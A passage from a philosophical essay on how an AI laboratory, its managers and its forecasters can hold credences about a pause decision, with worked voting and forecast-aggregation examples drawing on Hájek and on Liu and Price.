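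Publishing a number can also weaken a commitment. A laboratory that promises to pause after the trigger but gives itself a 60 per cent chance of doing so sounds like a smoker who says she will quit but probably won't. Later managers could treat the other 40 per cent as permission not to pause. If the laboratory publishes the number anyway, it should say which part depends on a rule it has adopted and which part is a guess about whether its managers will follow the rule.

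### Predicting and deciding in different offices

Hájek thinks the crowding-out thesis is especially implausible for groups. We attribute beliefs and even credences to groups, and groups deliberate, so if the thesis holds at all, it should presumably hold for them too. The comparison with the duck-rabbit drawing doesn't help here, because a group has no conscious experience of its own and so doesn't see itself in one way or another. Hájek suggests this may be part of why the thesis is so implausible for groups.

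A laboratory can also divide the work, so even if one person can't predict and decide at once, forecasters can estimate the probability of a pause while managers discuss whether to pause. At Anthropic, for instance, specialists assess the risks and other staff review their work, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about development.

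The managers themselves may have a smaller credence gap than a person deciding alone. Suppose five managers will decide on a pause by majority vote. One of them is undecided, and she thinks each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. If she votes for the pause, it needs at least two of the other four votes, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 0.69. If she votes against, it needs at least three, which has a probability of 5/16, or about 0.31. On the strong thesis she has no credence about her own vote, so she can't give a single probability for the pause, but she knows that it lies between 0.31 and 0.69. With more voters, the range would usually be narrower.

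In a laboratory that is deciding whether to pause, each manager may have a fairly narrow range of probabilities for a pause, and the forecasting team may have an exact probability. Whether the laboratory itself has a credence depends on whether the team's probability counts as the laboratory's own. The team resembles the phone in Liu and Price's example, which predicts its owner's choices. Liu and Price describe a hybrid agent that uses the phone's credences wherever the owner has none, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent who is responsible for the decision.

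In Liu and Price's tennis example, a phone that only predicts the umpiring system's rulings isn't part of that system. If the authorities gave the phone the power to make rulings, it would become part of the system, but then there would be no ruling until the phone had finished its work.

The same choice arises for the forecasting team. If its members only advise, they can estimate the chance of a pause throughout the meeting, but by Liu and Price's standard their estimate isn't the laboratory's credence. If the managers give them votes, they become part of the body that decides. On the strong thesis, each member then has no credence about her own vote, and the team cannot give an estimate while it is deciding how to vote.

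Unlike a phone, however, the forecasters work for the laboratory, which is responsible for what they do and can be at fault for ignoring them. The laboratory can also act on their number. Suppose it rents computing power and can pay 10 for the right to cancel the contract, which would save it 60 if it paused. Buying the right is worthwhile if the chance of a pause is above 10/60, or about 0.167. If the finance department buys it because the forecasters put the chance at 0.215, the laboratory is acting on their number as an agent normally acts on a credence. It seems reasonable to call the number the laboratory's credence for that purpose, even if the managers have never discussed it. If nobody reads the forecasters' report, the number is only the opinion of some of the laboratory's employees.

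The forecasters may also disagree. Suppose there are two of them, and both put the chance of a pause without the trigger at 0.05. They give different figures for the trigger and for a pause after it:

| | Chance of the trigger | Chance of a pause after the trigger | Chance of a pause within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Her colleague | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.155 |

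If the laboratory averages the forecasters' final answers, it gets 0.155. If it instead averages their figures for the trigger and for a pause after the trigger, it gets 0.3 and 0.6, and the sum then gives 0.215. It should buy the right to cancel at 0.215 but not at 0.155. Neither forecaster has made an arithmetic mistake. Until the laboratory chooses a way to combine their opinions, it may have no single credence about the pause, even while nobody there is deliberating about whether to pause.
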